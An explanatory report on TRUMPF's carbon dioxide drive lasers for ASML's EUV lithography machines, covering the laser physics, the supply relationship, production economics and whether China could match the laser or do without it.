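# TRUMPF's carbon dioxide lasers in ASML's EUV machines: a component with one supplier

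## How the laser makes extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of advanced computer chips. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. Each machine depends on a carbon dioxide laser from TRUMPF, a family-owned maker of machine tools and lasers in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. The laser's infrared pulses hit droplets of molten tin and turn them into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma emits the EUV light used for printing. ASML buys the laser only from TRUMPF, and people who want to limit China's chipmaking often name it as a point of leverage. How much leverage it provides depends largely on how hard the laser is to build.

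### The scanner and its light source

The lithography machine, or scanner, works rather like a slide projector. It shines light on a mask carrying the pattern of one layer and projects a reduced image onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. The chipmaker repeats this with different masks, about 100 times per chip according to *EUV Lithography* (2020), from the Deutscher Zukunftspreis (German Future Prize). Developers from TRUMPF, the mirror maker Zeiss and a Fraunhofer institute won the prize that year.

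Shorter wavelengths print finer details. The older generation of scanners uses 193-nanometre light, and chipmakers can print smaller features with it by splitting one layer over two or four exposures, which adds steps. EUV light requires fewer steps. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* product page, the machine is for volume production of "2 nm" logic chips and leading-edge DRAM memory. Advanced AI chips use both, with fast memory beside a processor that has as many transistors as possible. Chipmakers therefore need EUV for density and cost, though it is physically possible to make a good chip without it.

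Every material absorbs EUV light, including air, so the light has to travel in a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Even good EUV mirrors reflect less than 70 percent of it. In *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), engineers at ASML and its light-source subsidiary Cymer, calculate that ten reflections at 67 percent each pass only about 2 percent of the light. They want 200 watts at the scanner's entrance for 100 wafers an hour and expect little more than half a watt at the wafer, so there must be other losses besides those at the mirrors. These losses are why the industry cares so much about source power, the EUV power in watts that the light source delivers to the scanner.

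The drive laser, whose pulses heat the tin, stands on the floor below the clean room with its power generators and cooling equipment. An enclosed pipe carries the beam up to a vacuum vessel next to the scanner. Inside the vessel, a droplet generator fires a stream of tin past a bowl-shaped collector mirror, and the beam enters through a hole in the middle of the mirror. The plasma forms at one focus of the mirror, which gathers the EUV light and sends it to the other focus, at a small opening into the scanner.

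### One pulse, from seed to plasma

Each pulse begins in one of two seed lasers, small lasers that produce weak, precisely timed pulses. There are two because each droplet needs two pulses, and their output averages a few watts. The pulses then pass through a chain of amplifiers, which contain excited gas that adds energy to the light. TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* puts the total gain at more than 10,000 over five stages. According to TRUMPF, the first stage, which is part of the seed module, raises the power to about 100 watts. Four large power amplifiers provide the remaining gain. If the seed supplies 4 watts and the chain ends at 40 kilowatts, the first stage multiplies the power by 25 and the other four together multiply it by 400, or about 4.5 each.

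The beam then travels through as much as 30 metres of pipe, according to *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier \| Winston, 2026), an industry newsletter. It must hit a droplet 20 to 30 micrometres across moving at 60 to 120 metres a second. At 80 metres a second, a 30-micrometre droplet travels its own width in less than 0.4 microseconds, so the control system triggers each seed pulse from the droplet's measured position.

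A single shot would waste most of its energy because the droplet is smaller than the spot to which the optics focus the beam, as TRUMPF's *Flashes of light in a vacuum* explains. The laser therefore fires twice. The weaker pre-pulse flattens the droplet into a disc or spreads it into a thin cloud, and the main pulse turns this larger target into plasma. This raises the conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy hitting the tin that comes out as usable EUV light. On one ASML development source, Fomenkov and colleagues report an efficiency of about 1 percent without a pre-pulse and about 2.5 percent with one. Better pulse shapes and less dense targets later raised this above 5 percent. ASML's planned 1,000-watt source adds another pre-pulse to thin out the disc, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* describes.

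The main pulse strips roughly ten electrons from each tin atom, and the resulting ions radiate strongly around 13.5 nanometres. TRUMPF and the prize documents put the plasma at 220,000 °C. The physics literature gives higher temperatures. *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (Zakharov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives 30 to 50 electronvolts, or about 350,000 to 580,000 degrees.

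### Inside an amplifier

The gas in each amplifier is carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen and helium. A radio-frequency field drives electrons through the gas, the electrons set nitrogen molecules vibrating, and the nitrogen passes this energy to carbon dioxide in collisions. When a pulse of light with a wavelength of about 10.6 micrometres passes through, it causes the excited carbon dioxide molecules to release more light of the same wavelength and direction. This strengthens the pulse and uses up some of the energy stored in the gas.

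Most of the electrical energy stays in the gas as heat, and hot carbon dioxide amplifies light poorly. The helium helps remove this heat, and pumps circulate the mixture at high speed to carry the heat away. The beam enters and leaves through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorb very little of it and conduct heat well. TRUMPF already built carbon dioxide lasers with continuous beams of more than ten kilowatts, but sending short pulses through such equipment, one stage after another, was new.

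Simple tuning can add little more power. In the talk *Beam Quality of Pulsed High Power CO2-Lasers*, TRUMPF developer Kaschke (2018) reported that 60 percent more cooling water raised an amplifier's power by about 1 percent. Adjusting the gas mixture separately for each stage added about 1 percent, and fitting the beam better to each amplifier added about 2 percent. Shorter pulses helped far more. By the generation that gave 250 watts of EUV light, the laser's average power had fallen by 13 percent and its peak power had risen by 82 percent. Raising the pulse rate by 20 percent increased average power by only 10 percent and reduced the energy of each pulse by about 10 percent, because the gas had not fully recovered between pulses.

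### Why 10.6 micrometres suits tin

A photon from this laser carries about one eight-hundredth of the energy of an EUV photon. The laser heats the tin, and its wavelength determines where in the plasma the heat goes.

Laser light cannot penetrate a plasma beyond a certain density of free electrons, the critical density, which falls with the square of the wavelength:

$$n_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

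Zakharov and colleagues put the limit for 10.6 micrometres at $10^{19}$ electrons per cubic centimetre. For a 1-micrometre laser it is about a hundred times higher. The longer wavelength therefore heats a much less dense plasma, which helps because tin plasma absorbs the EUV light it emits. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064–10.6 µm range* (Hemminga, Versolato and Sheil, 2022) gives an optical depth for EUV light of about 0.5 with a carbon dioxide laser and about 6 with a 1-micrometre laser. Optical depth measures how strongly a layer absorbs light. Light that crosses a layer of optical depth $\tau$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\tau}$ of its strength, so some 60 percent passes through the first plasma and a quarter of 1 percent through the second. The plasma re-emits much of the absorbed energy, but partly at wavelengths that the mirrors cannot use. Solid-state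 lasers, which amplify light in a crystal, glass or fibre and usually work at 1 to 2 micrometres, heat a denser plasma than carbon dioxide lasers do.

The long wavelength also has a drawback, which is that much of the laser light reflects off the plasma before the tin can absorb it when the plasma's edge is steep. In simulations of bare, spherical droplets, Hemminga and colleagues found the best conversion efficiency near 4 micrometres, where the two effects balance. That result does not apply directly to ASML's machines, because the pre-pulse spreads the tin out and makes the plasma's edge less steep, which lets more of the light in, though some still reflects back.

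### Light that comes back

ASML's earliest production sources, delivered from 2010, used this reflection instead of a seed laser. A grating or mirror closed one end of the amplifier chain, and each droplet acted as the mirror at the other end as it crossed the focus, so the laser fired by itself at the right moment. The design was simple, but nobody could control the shape of the pulse, and the sources produced about 10 watts. Seeded amplifiers removed that limit, but the droplet's reflection became a problem in them.

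An amplifier strengthens light travelling through it in either direction. *Amplifying pulsed laser radiation for EUV radiation production*, a TRUMPF patent (Schulz, Krauss and Wissert, 2019), gives the growth of weak light over a distance $x$ in the gas as $I(x) = I_0 e^{gx}$, where $g$ is the gain. Even a faint reflection can therefore return strong enough to damage optics. The pre-pulse is weaker than the main pulse, but its reflection is the bigger problem. The pre-pulse leaves most of the stored energy in the gas and strikes a shiny, round droplet, and its reflection passes back through the amplifiers before the main pulse has emptied them. The main pulse leaves little energy in the gas to amplify its own reflection.

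Reflections also make the amplifiers lase on their own, which drains energy meant for the next shot. Some stray light reflects forward again and breaks up the droplet before the main pulse arrives.

Ordinary isolators, which pass light one way only, distort or fail at kilowatt powers, and they never block everything. TRUMPF and ASML patented several ways round this:

- *Polarisation.* *Amplifier arrangement and driver laser arrangement for an EUV light source* (2021), which TRUMPF filed in December 2013, places a polarising filter at a point where the beam exceeds 500 watts, with a phase shifter between it and the reflecting surface.
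- *Detuning.* Schulz and colleagues shift the pre-pulse slightly off the frequency that the gas amplifies best, so that both it and its reflection gain less.
- *Timing.* *Optical isolation module* (2023), an ASML patent, gives the two shots slightly different wavelengths, so that mirrors can steer the pre-pulse through a germanium crystal. Sound waves in the crystal deflect light. The crystal is clear when the pre-pulse goes out, switches in 375 nanoseconds, and throws the reflection aside when it returns after about 400.

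Kaschke showed TRUMPF's product with a seed-isolation module between the first amplifier and the four large ones. TRUMPF also runs the large amplifiers slightly below their maximum, because too much light would come back for full power to be usable on the droplet.

It is less clear how much the isolation increased EUV output. Frontier \| Winston credits the isolation module with roughly doubling the EUV light per shot. In *EUV techology*, a profile by Burgbacher that TRUMPF published in 2020, the developer Michael Kösters attributes the factor of two to the whole High Power Seed Module, which also shapes the pulses. Without it, he says, output would have stayed "well below 125" wafers an hour; with the isolation module, ASML's machines reached 175. The prize documents describe feedback from the droplet as a major challenge but don't quantify the gain from suppressing it. ASML's patent reports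 that its own isolator increased EUV light by about 20 percent on average. Fomenkov and colleagues report that a new seed system with better isolation, more pre-amplification and better pulse shaping raised conversion efficiency from about 2.5 to about 4 percent on the same type of amplifier chain. The doubling therefore probably came from the seed module as a whole, with isolation contributing a smaller part directly and also allowing a stronger seed.

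### The energy budget

Amplifying the 4-watt seed 10,000 times gives 40 kilowatts, which heise online's *EUV Lithography* also gives as today's upper figure. At 50,000 droplets a second, that is 0.8 joules per droplet for the pre-pulse and main pulse together, or about 0.67 joules at the newer rate of 60,000. Because the main pulse peaks at several megawatts, it can last only one or two tenths of a microsecond.

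The table shows how much of the 40 kilowatts is left at each step up to the scanner's entrance, based on loss figures from Fomenkov and colleagues. The conversion efficiency includes only light emitted into the half-sphere facing the collector (a solid angle of 6.28 steradians). The hydrogen slows tin ions and cleans tin off the mirror.

| Step | Share kept | Power left | Per droplet, at 60,000 a second |
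|---|---|---|---|
| Laser light on the tin | – | 40,000 W | 667 mJ |
| EUV light from the plasma | 5% | 2,000 W | 33 mJ |
| Light that reaches the collector (5.5 steradians) | 88% | 1,750 W | 29 mJ |
| Reflection at the collector | at most 70% | 1,230 W | 20 mJ |
| Passage through hydrogen gas | 70–80% | 860–980 W | 14–16 mJ |

Real sources deliver less power than the table shows. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives 600 watts for ASML's strongest industrial source, which is 10 millijoules per droplet and 1.5 percent of the laser power. The table's figures are higher partly because they assume that all the laser light hits the tin and that the collector is clean and equally reflective everywhere. They also don't subtract the power that the control system holds in reserve to keep each exposure even, which was about 30 percent in an early seeded source.

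The laser draws far more power than its beam carries. Nagahama, Nishimiya and colleagues (2026), in *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency*, put the efficiency of carbon dioxide lasers at about 3 percent from the socket to the beam, with a total draw close to 1 megawatt. Those figures fit the 30-kilowatt laser of 2020; at the same efficiency, a 40-kilowatt laser would draw 1.3 megawatts. For ASML's newest type of scanner, the EXE:5000 series, the same paper gives up to 33,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 1.4 megawatts. The consultancy TechInsights, which van Gerven (2025) cites in *Shining brighter*, gives nearly the same figure, 12.2 gigawatt-hours a year. An EUV output of 600 watts is about 0.04 percent of that draw.

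## The case that no one else can supply the laser soon

People who think TRUMPF's position is safe credit its years of development and manufacturing experience more than any secret. TRUMPF and ASML's public patents describe how they keep reflected light out of the amplifiers. A new supplier would still have to repeat years of development alongside a scanner maker, then build about one laser a week with consistent performance, while ASML keeps asking for more power. *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech* (Kuo, 2026) reports that TRUMPF attributes its lead to more than 40 years of research and more than 20 years of work with ASML to make EUV an industrial technology.

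### Twenty years of joint development

The work began with Cymer, a San Diego company that made lasers for the older generation of scanners. According to Frontier | Winston, Cymer came to TRUMPF in Ditzingen in 2005 to ask for a pulsed carbon dioxide laser with more power and a higher pulse rate than any built before. Peter Leibinger, who ran TRUMPF's laser business, gave the project a 5 percent chance of commercial success. He approved it anyway, partly because his researchers had worked only for TRUMPF's own machine tool business, and he wanted to test them against an outsider's seemingly unreachable targets. By 2007 or 2008, the team had grown to 15 to 20 engineers.

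The date fits TRUMPF's count of more than 20 years with ASML if the count includes the years when Cymer was the customer. Only the newsletter gives the 5 percent figure. Even if Leibinger did estimate 5 percent, people repeat the estimate because the project succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how hard the task was.

ASML completed its purchase of Cymer in May 2013 and became TRUMPF's direct customer. TRUMPF then prepared for volume production before it had the orders. In late 2014 it founded a subsidiary to develop and make the amplifiers, and in June 2015 it announced new buildings for the subsidiary in Ditzingen. *TRUMPF invests nearly $80M in EUV laser facility in Ditzingen* (Overton, 2015) describes a project costing more than €70 million, with almost 34,000 square metres of production halls, clean rooms and test areas, and office space for 270 jobs. Four months later TRUMPF was still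 only expecting "major orders" for its amplifiers, according to *Trumpf* (2015), an article on the trade site Optics.org.

The Leibinger family bought out TRUMPF's last outside investor in 2003, and Peter Leibinger has credited family ownership with the patience that the laser needed in its first decade. A company with impatient shareholders might have stopped earlier. By 2017, Frontier | Winston reports, TRUMPF had put about €250 million into EUV. The subsidiary had some 350 people, and about 40 of them worked permanently at ASML in Veldhoven, where engineers can see how the laser behaves when it fires at tin in a real source. A rival would find this arrangement hard to copy, and without access to a working scanner it would have to guess how its own laser would behave.

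In October 2017 TRUMPF bought 85 percent of Access Laser, a company near Seattle that made the seed lasers, according to *Trumpf consolidates EUV lithography supply chain with Access Laser deal* (Optics.org, 2017). Holton (2017) reports in *Trumpf acquires majority stake in EUV source maker Access Laser* that the company employed about 60 people in the United States and China and made precision lasers with outputs from 0.1 to 50 watts. Its Chinese site was near Shenzhen.

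The purchase brought the seed laser in-house, but TRUMPF still buys important parts from others. II-VI, an American optics maker, supplies the diamond windows for the amplifiers and expanded its capacity for TRUMPF in 2018. A competitor would therefore have to learn to build the laser and also find or replace specialised suppliers.

ASML later handed TRUMPF the architecture and system engineering of the whole drive laser. According to Frontier | Winston, it did so because TRUMPF already supplied the modules, and ASML saw little sense in employing many engineers mainly to join them together. The newsletter is the only direct account of this handover, though it is consistent with an October press release in which TRUMPF (2025) said it had "fundamentally redeveloped" the system.

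If the account is right, the handover made it harder for another company to supply the laser. While ASML did the integration, another company could in principle have offered a better amplifier and left ASML to fit it in. Now a new supplier would have to deliver a complete laser, or ASML would have to rebuild the team it gave up.

### About one laser a week

ASML shipped 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Each scanner needs one drive laser, so if production keeps pace with shipments, TRUMPF finishes roughly one laser a week. Frontier | Winston puts assembly at about ten weeks, so nine or ten lasers must be under construction at any time. Each laser has about 450,000 parts, so TRUMPF and its suppliers have to get more than 20 million parts right each year.

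Published weights vary because they describe different lasers, and perhaps because they include different equipment:

- *The 2018 laser.* *EUV complexity*, a photo caption on Optics.org from that year, gives about 17 tonnes and more than 457,000 parts for the system as assembled at the customer's site.
- *The 40-kilowatt laser in current scanners.* Frontier | Winston gives more than 10 tonnes and 450,000 parts.
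- *The redesigned laser.* TRUMPF gives more than 20 tonnes and more than 450,000 parts.

The 17-tonne figure probably includes equipment that the 10-tonne figure for the current laser leaves out, since the laser is unlikely to have lost 7 tonnes while gaining power. If so, the redesign added less weight than a comparison of 10 and 20 tonnes suggests. The number of parts has hardly changed.

The money involved is modest by the standards of the chip industry. TRUMPF's consolidated accounts, *Konzernabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.07.2024 bis zum 30.06.2025* (2026), report EUV sales of €724 million for 2024/25, down 23 percent from €943 million the year before. New EUV orders came to €794 million. ASML's shipments were rising while TRUMPF's EUV sales fell, so ASML may have been using up lasers or spare parts it had bought earlier.

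TRUMPF forecast slightly higher EUV sales and fewer new orders for 2025/26. Group sales were almost flat at €4.34 billion (preliminary figures, TRUMPF, 2026), and Frontier | Winston reports that EUV was the division that grew. The annual results TRUMPF presented on 15 October 2026 showed an eightfold rise in operating profit from the previous year's very low level. *Trumpf ist wieder zurück in der Gewinnspur und verachtfacht seinen Betriebsgewinn* (Mikisch, 2026) links the recovery to the AI boom.

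These figures also help explain why ASML hasn't pushed for a second supplier. TRUMPF's 2024/25 sales were roughly €16 million per scanner shipped, and some of that presumably pays for service and spare parts. ASML's EUV revenue of €11.6 billion in 2025 comes to about €240 million per scanner, so the laser is 6 or 7 percent of the machine's price. If competition cut the laser's price by a fifth, ASML would save little more than 1 percent of what it charges for a scanner, and a less reliable laser could easily cost ASML's customers more than that in lost production.

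The economics look worse for a rival. It would have to spend hundreds of millions of euros to compete for part of a market of about 50 lasers a year, and the only buyer already has a supplier it likes.

### A specification that keeps rising

A competitor that matched TRUMPF's current laser would still be behind its next one. In October 2025 ASML gave TRUMPF a supplier award for a new laser that had just reached "first light", its first successful test. TRUMPF planned to start series production and deliver the first units in 2026. ASML's head of sourcing, Sheila Leenders, said the new lasers should "increase availability and power of our EUV products at lower energy consumption". In September 2026 Frontier | Winston reported that series production had begun, but did not mention a delivery.

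The reason for the redesign is ASML's plan to raise source power from 600 watts, in its strongest industrial source today, to 1,000 watts, which it has already reached in a proof of concept. At today's yield of about 1.5 percent from laser to scanner, 1,000 watts would take a laser of about 67 kilowatts. If the laser stayed at 40 kilowatts, the yield would have to rise to 2.5 percent. ASML and TRUMPF will probably need both a more powerful laser and a higher yield, and simple tuning of the existing amplifiers won't provide much of the improvement.

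The record so far suggests that higher laser power explains less than half of the gain in ASML's source power. Frontier | Winston reports that the laser grew from 30 kilowatts in 2018 to 40 today, an increase of a third. Over roughly the same period, ASML's source power rose from 250 to 600 watts, an increase of 140 percent. Most of that gain must have come from better pulse shapes, better-prepared tin and smaller losses on the way to the scanner. ASML and TRUMPF could find these improvements because they were adjusting the laser and the source together. A company that built a 40-kilowatt laser on its own would still lack the settings that make it useful.

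Demand for stronger lasers also looks secure. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML is staying with laser-produced plasma, the method of heating tin with a laser, and aiming for 1,000 watts with it. *ASML supplier Trumpf says South Korea EUV demand is growing faster* (Kuo, 2026) reports that TRUMPF expects laser power to help determine how fast chipmakers adopt High-NA scanners, ASML's newest type, whose optics resolve finer detail. That market is still small, as ASML counted revenue from only four such systems in its 2025 annual report, all for customers' research and development sites.

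The rising specification protects TRUMPF mainly against companies that want to sell to ASML. A chipmaker that can't buy ASML's machines has no reason to wait for a 1,000-watt source, and might accept one that ASML's customers would reject as too slow.

### Ability or exclusivity

TRUMPF may be the only supplier because nobody else can make the laser, or because ASML and TRUMPF have agreed not to look elsewhere. TRUMPF calls the partnership "close and exclusive" but does not specify which company the exclusivity binds. At least part of TRUMPF's position therefore comes from an arrangement between the companies, which can change faster than an industry can learn to build a new laser.

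Other companies could do much of the work of building the laser, as Gigaphoton, a Japanese company owned by Komatsu that makes lithography light sources, has shown. In the 2010s it developed an EUV source on the same principle as ASML's, in which a solid-state laser hits tin droplets with a pre-pulse and a carbon dioxide laser then fires at them. Mitsubishi Electric, which builds carbon dioxide lasers for cutting metal, as TRUMPF does, supplied the large amplifiers. Gigaphoton reported about 250 watts of EUV power from a prototype around the time ASML reached the same level.

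Gigaphoton lacked a scanner to put its source in. ASML owned Cymer and did not need a competing source, and Nikon and Canon, the other two makers of advanced scanners, had given up on EUV. Gigaphoton's source never went into volume production.

This weakens the claim that only TRUMPF could ever have built such a laser, but it does much less to weaken the claim that nobody else can supply one soon. Gigaphoton's best results came from a prototype under test, and a laser in a chip factory has to run day and night for years. ASML's sources have also more than doubled in power since then. If ASML asked Mitsubishi Electric to be a second supplier tomorrow and opened its laboratories to the company, Mitsubishi Electric would start well ahead of where TRUMPF was in 2005. It would probably still need several years to deliver lasers that ASML could ship, though this estimate is based on TRUMPF's history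 and nobody has tested it.

The Japanese precedent is of limited help to China because the company with the most relevant experience after TRUMPF is in Japan, which also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. Gigaphoton has shown that a second team can make the method work, but that doesn't give China a supplier.

TRUMPF is less confident in its own accounts than its admirers are. It lists the deliberate poaching of skilled staff as a significant risk, and warns that rivals with faster and cheaper development could threaten its technological lead. Both warnings cover the whole group, and the second is probably more about ordinary industrial lasers, where TRUMPF describes strong price pressure in China, than about EUV. The risk of poaching is more relevant here. If the barrier is largely what a few hundred people have learned, hiring some of them is the obvious way for a rival to shorten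 the twenty years. Those hires couldn't bring the factory, the suppliers or the access to ASML's scanners with them, but they would know which approaches had already failed.

### What TRUMPF and ASML need from each other

ASML and TRUMPF depend on each other. EUV sales made up 16.7 percent of TRUMPF's group sales in 2024/25. ASML bought more from TRUMPF than all the customers in Germany, the group's largest national market, where sales were €700 million. TRUMPF books almost all its EUV sales in the Netherlands because ASML is the customer, and it reports them separately, as a "cooperation", so that they don't distort the regional figures.

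TRUMPF has no other large customer for this laser. If ASML changed to another kind of light source, the buildings in Ditzingen and much of the know-how would lose most of their value. TRUMPF therefore has a strong commercial reason to protect the relationship, apart from any legal limit on what it may sell to others. It also couldn't withhold lasers from ASML for long without hurting itself badly.

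ASML can't ship a working EUV scanner without the laser, but it runs short of optics first. In its 2025 annual report, ASML says its output of lithography machines is limited by the capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes its optics, according to James (2026) in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, ASML depends on both Zeiss and TRUMPF when it tries to raise production. The shortage matters more as demand grows. In October 2026, ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and warned of bottlenecks in meeting demand from AI (Euronews, *ASML meldet Rekordumsatz von 11,7 Mrd. € und warnt vor Engpässen*, 2026).

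As long as the supply of Zeiss's optics limits how many scanners ASML can build, a second laser supplier wouldn't increase that number, which is another reason for ASML not to pay for one. This limit is weak evidence of how easily ASML could replace either company, because a part can be in good supply and still have only one maker. But a competitor that built the laser would still lack the optics, the component that ASML itself finds hardest to get in sufficient numbers.

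## The case that China can match the laser or do without it

TRUMPF leads in meeting ASML's requirements, but a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy ASML's machines has different requirements. It needs enough EUV light to make its own chips, at a cost that it or the state will bear. It can accept a weaker source, which could use another kind of laser or no large laser at all.

### How much light would be enough

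In 2018 a 250-watt source supported 125 wafers an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). At that ratio, a 100-watt source would support 50 wafers an hour, or 1,200 exposures a day. If an advanced chip needs 20 EUV layers, one machine could do all the EUV work on 60 wafers a day. Ten machines running half the time would complete about 9,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds roughly 60 AI processors of the largest size, so the machines would produce about half a million processors a month before subtracting defective ones.

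This estimate is generous to China because it assumes that a Chinese scanner's mirrors pass as much light as ASML's and that the resist needs no more light than it did in 2018. But even a third of that output would matter to a country that can't buy the machines, and a government might pay for it even if a commercial chipmaker would not.

### Carbon dioxide lasers

The most direct route is to build a laser like TRUMPF's. Mitsubishi Electric made substantial progress toward one, working with Gigaphoton. Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton develops laser for high-output EUV light sources* reports that their drive laser produced more than 20 kilowatts, at a time when Gigaphoton's prototype source averaged only 15 watts of EUV light. A Chinese team could start from the published patents and the knowledge that the method works.

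No Chinese group is publicly known to have built a pulsed carbon dioxide laser with tens of kilowatts of power. China's laser industry has grown mainly around fibre and other solid-state lasers for cutting and welding, so China is more likely to replace TRUMPF's laser with a solid-state one than to build an equivalent carbon dioxide laser.

### Solid-state lasers at 1 and 2 micrometres

The best-documented Chinese work comes from Lin Nan's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics*, Hu, He and colleagues (2025) fired a 1-micrometre crystal laser at solid tin. As they raised the intensity, conversion efficiency rose to 3.42 percent and then fell. At the peak, about 7 percent of the plasma's EUV light was in the narrow band the mirrors reflect. Conversion efficiency counts only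 the light going into one half-sphere, so it cannot exceed half that share, or about 3.5 percent, and the experiment had almost reached this limit. A Dutch group has measured a share of about 13 percent with a 1-micrometre laser, which would put the limit near 6 percent.

Each of the Shanghai shots hit a fresh patch of solid metal, but a production source has to hit tens of thousands of droplets a second. The team has not yet measured the debris. Hu and colleagues suggest starting with a kilowatt laser, which would give a few watts of EUV light, enough to test exposures and inspect masks.

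A source for chipmaking needs a much more powerful laser. In the carbon dioxide sources, between 30 and 50 percent of the EUV light from the plasma reaches the scanner. With similar losses and 3.4 percent conversion, delivering 100 watts to the scanner would take a laser of roughly 6 to 10 kilowatts. Hu and colleagues describe pulsed solid-state lasers as having reached the kilowatt level, and ten kilowatts as a future prospect.

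Lasers at 2 micrometres make better plasmas but are weaker. Nagahama's team in Japan fired one at flat tin and got a conversion efficiency of 2.6 percent with a single beam, and 3.6 percent when they split the same energy between two beams, apparently because the plasma stayed hot for longer. The strongest 2-micrometre laser they cite has an average power of 270 watts, and heat damage to the crystal and optics makes it hard to go higher. That laser is probably Chinese, because the last author listed on its paper is a Y. Leng, and Leng Yuxin of the Shanghai institute worked on the 1-micrometre experiment.

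### What a shorter wavelength gains and loses

Solid-state lasers waste less electricity, but they heat denser tin, which absorbs more of its own EUV light. The table's last column is the laser's electrical efficiency multiplied by the measured conversion efficiency. The simulated values come from *Optimization of EUV output by experimentally validated radiation-hydrodynamic simulations* (Tanaka and colleagues, 2026), which covered more than 140,000 combinations of laser and target.

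| Laser wavelength | Simulated conversion | Measured conversion | Electrical efficiency of the laser | Socket to EUV light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | – | 3.4% in Shanghai, up to 4.9% elsewhere | about 20% | 0.7–1.0% |
| 2 µm | 4.64% | 3.6% on flat tin, at least 4% on droplets | 10–15% | 0.4–0.7% |
| 4 µm | 5.41% | little explored | – | – |
| 10.6 µm | 4.36% (at 10.5 µm) | 5–7% | about 3% | 0.15–0.2% |

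The simulations make carbon dioxide lasers look worse than they are. At 10.5 micrometres, Tanaka and colleagues got their best result with the longest pulse and largest target they tried, so the real optimum may lie outside the range they searched. Their best pulse lasted 30 nanoseconds, while ASML's main pulses last 100 to 200. In simulations by Hemminga and colleagues, efficiency peaked near 4 micrometres. When they assumed that the tin absorbed all the laser light, the peak disappeared, and efficiency rose with wavelength until it levelled off between 7 and 10.6 micrometres. ASML's pre-pulse brings the real plasma closer to full absorption. *Optimization of extreme ultra-violet light emitted from the CO2 laser-irradiated tin plasmas* (Sunahara, Hassanein and colleagues, 2023) estimates that carbon dioxide lasers could reach 10 percent efficiency.

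The efficiency figures at 2 micrometres are a little uncertain. For the best droplet experiment, Tanaka and colleagues quote 4.4 to 4.6 percent, which agrees well with their simulation. Nagahama and colleagues quote 4 percent for the same experiment and cite a correction published in 2025. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) reports 3 percent from an earlier experiment on tin disks. The efficiency in that experiment barely changed with longer or more intense pulses, so a stronger laser should give proportionally more light.

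Better targets can also increase the useful light produced with a 1-micrometre laser. In *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas*, Polek, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fired a weak pulse at the back of a thin tin foil to blow a cloud of tin off the front, then heated the cloud with a stronger pulse. The cloud was 100 to 1,000 times less dense than solid tin and gave up to 35 percent more useful light than the foil alone. They measured only this relative gain, so the result can't be added to the Shanghai figure.

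A solid-state source might produce two to six times as much EUV light per unit of electricity as today's carbon dioxide lasers. An American project that van Gerven describes is investigating a tenfold gain, which would require a laser that is 30 to 40 percent efficient and the conversion of 5 percent of its light to EUV. The saving would be minor for China, because a laser drawing 1.3 megawatts all year uses little more than €1 million of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, while an ASML scanner costs about €240 million. Solid-state lasers appeal to China more because its industry already makes them.

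### Sources without a large drive laser

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology are developing a discharge plasma source, in which a strong electric current compresses and heats tin vapour. Some designs use a small laser to vaporise the tin first, but none needs a 40-kilowatt one. The Harbin group has publicised the right wavelength and a compact design, but not a source power or conversion efficiency that outsiders could compare with ASML's.

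The unsolved problem with discharge sources is the electrodes. They sit close to the plasma, so raising the power heats and erodes them more, and the eroded metal adds to the debris. An early ASML test scanner used a discharge source, but ASML chose laser-produced plasma for volume production. China might tolerate changing the electrodes often, though this would reduce the machine's output.

In an accelerator source, fast electrons circling in a ring would emit the EUV light, so the source would need neither tin nor a drive laser. These sources are still proposals, and they would require facilities the size of a building.

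### The Shenzhen prototype

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) describes a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. People familiar with the project, whose account TechSpot summarises, said the team completed the machine in early 2025 and that it fills nearly a whole factory floor. It had generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (Semafor, 2025) adds that former ASML engineers, working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines.

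The prototype shows that experience can move to China faster than TRUMPF's twenty years of development would suggest. It is weaker evidence that Chinese suppliers can make the parts, since some of the prototype's parts came from ASML machines. People outside the project don't know its source power or the type of its drive laser, so they can't tell how close it is to a useful output.

### Langdao's light source

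A Tsinghua University group that studies gas-discharge plasmas founded Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (2026). In October 2026 the company showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, where staff claimed that 90 percent of it was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away.

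Langdao's listed model, the FlintNano, has a 1,000-watt drive laser and an EUV output above 15 watts. EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on show. HardverFokusz's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives a conversion efficiency above 2 percent. At 2 percent, a 1,000-watt laser would produce 20 watts of EUV light at the plasma, so the listed output is plausible if Langdao measured it close to the plasma.

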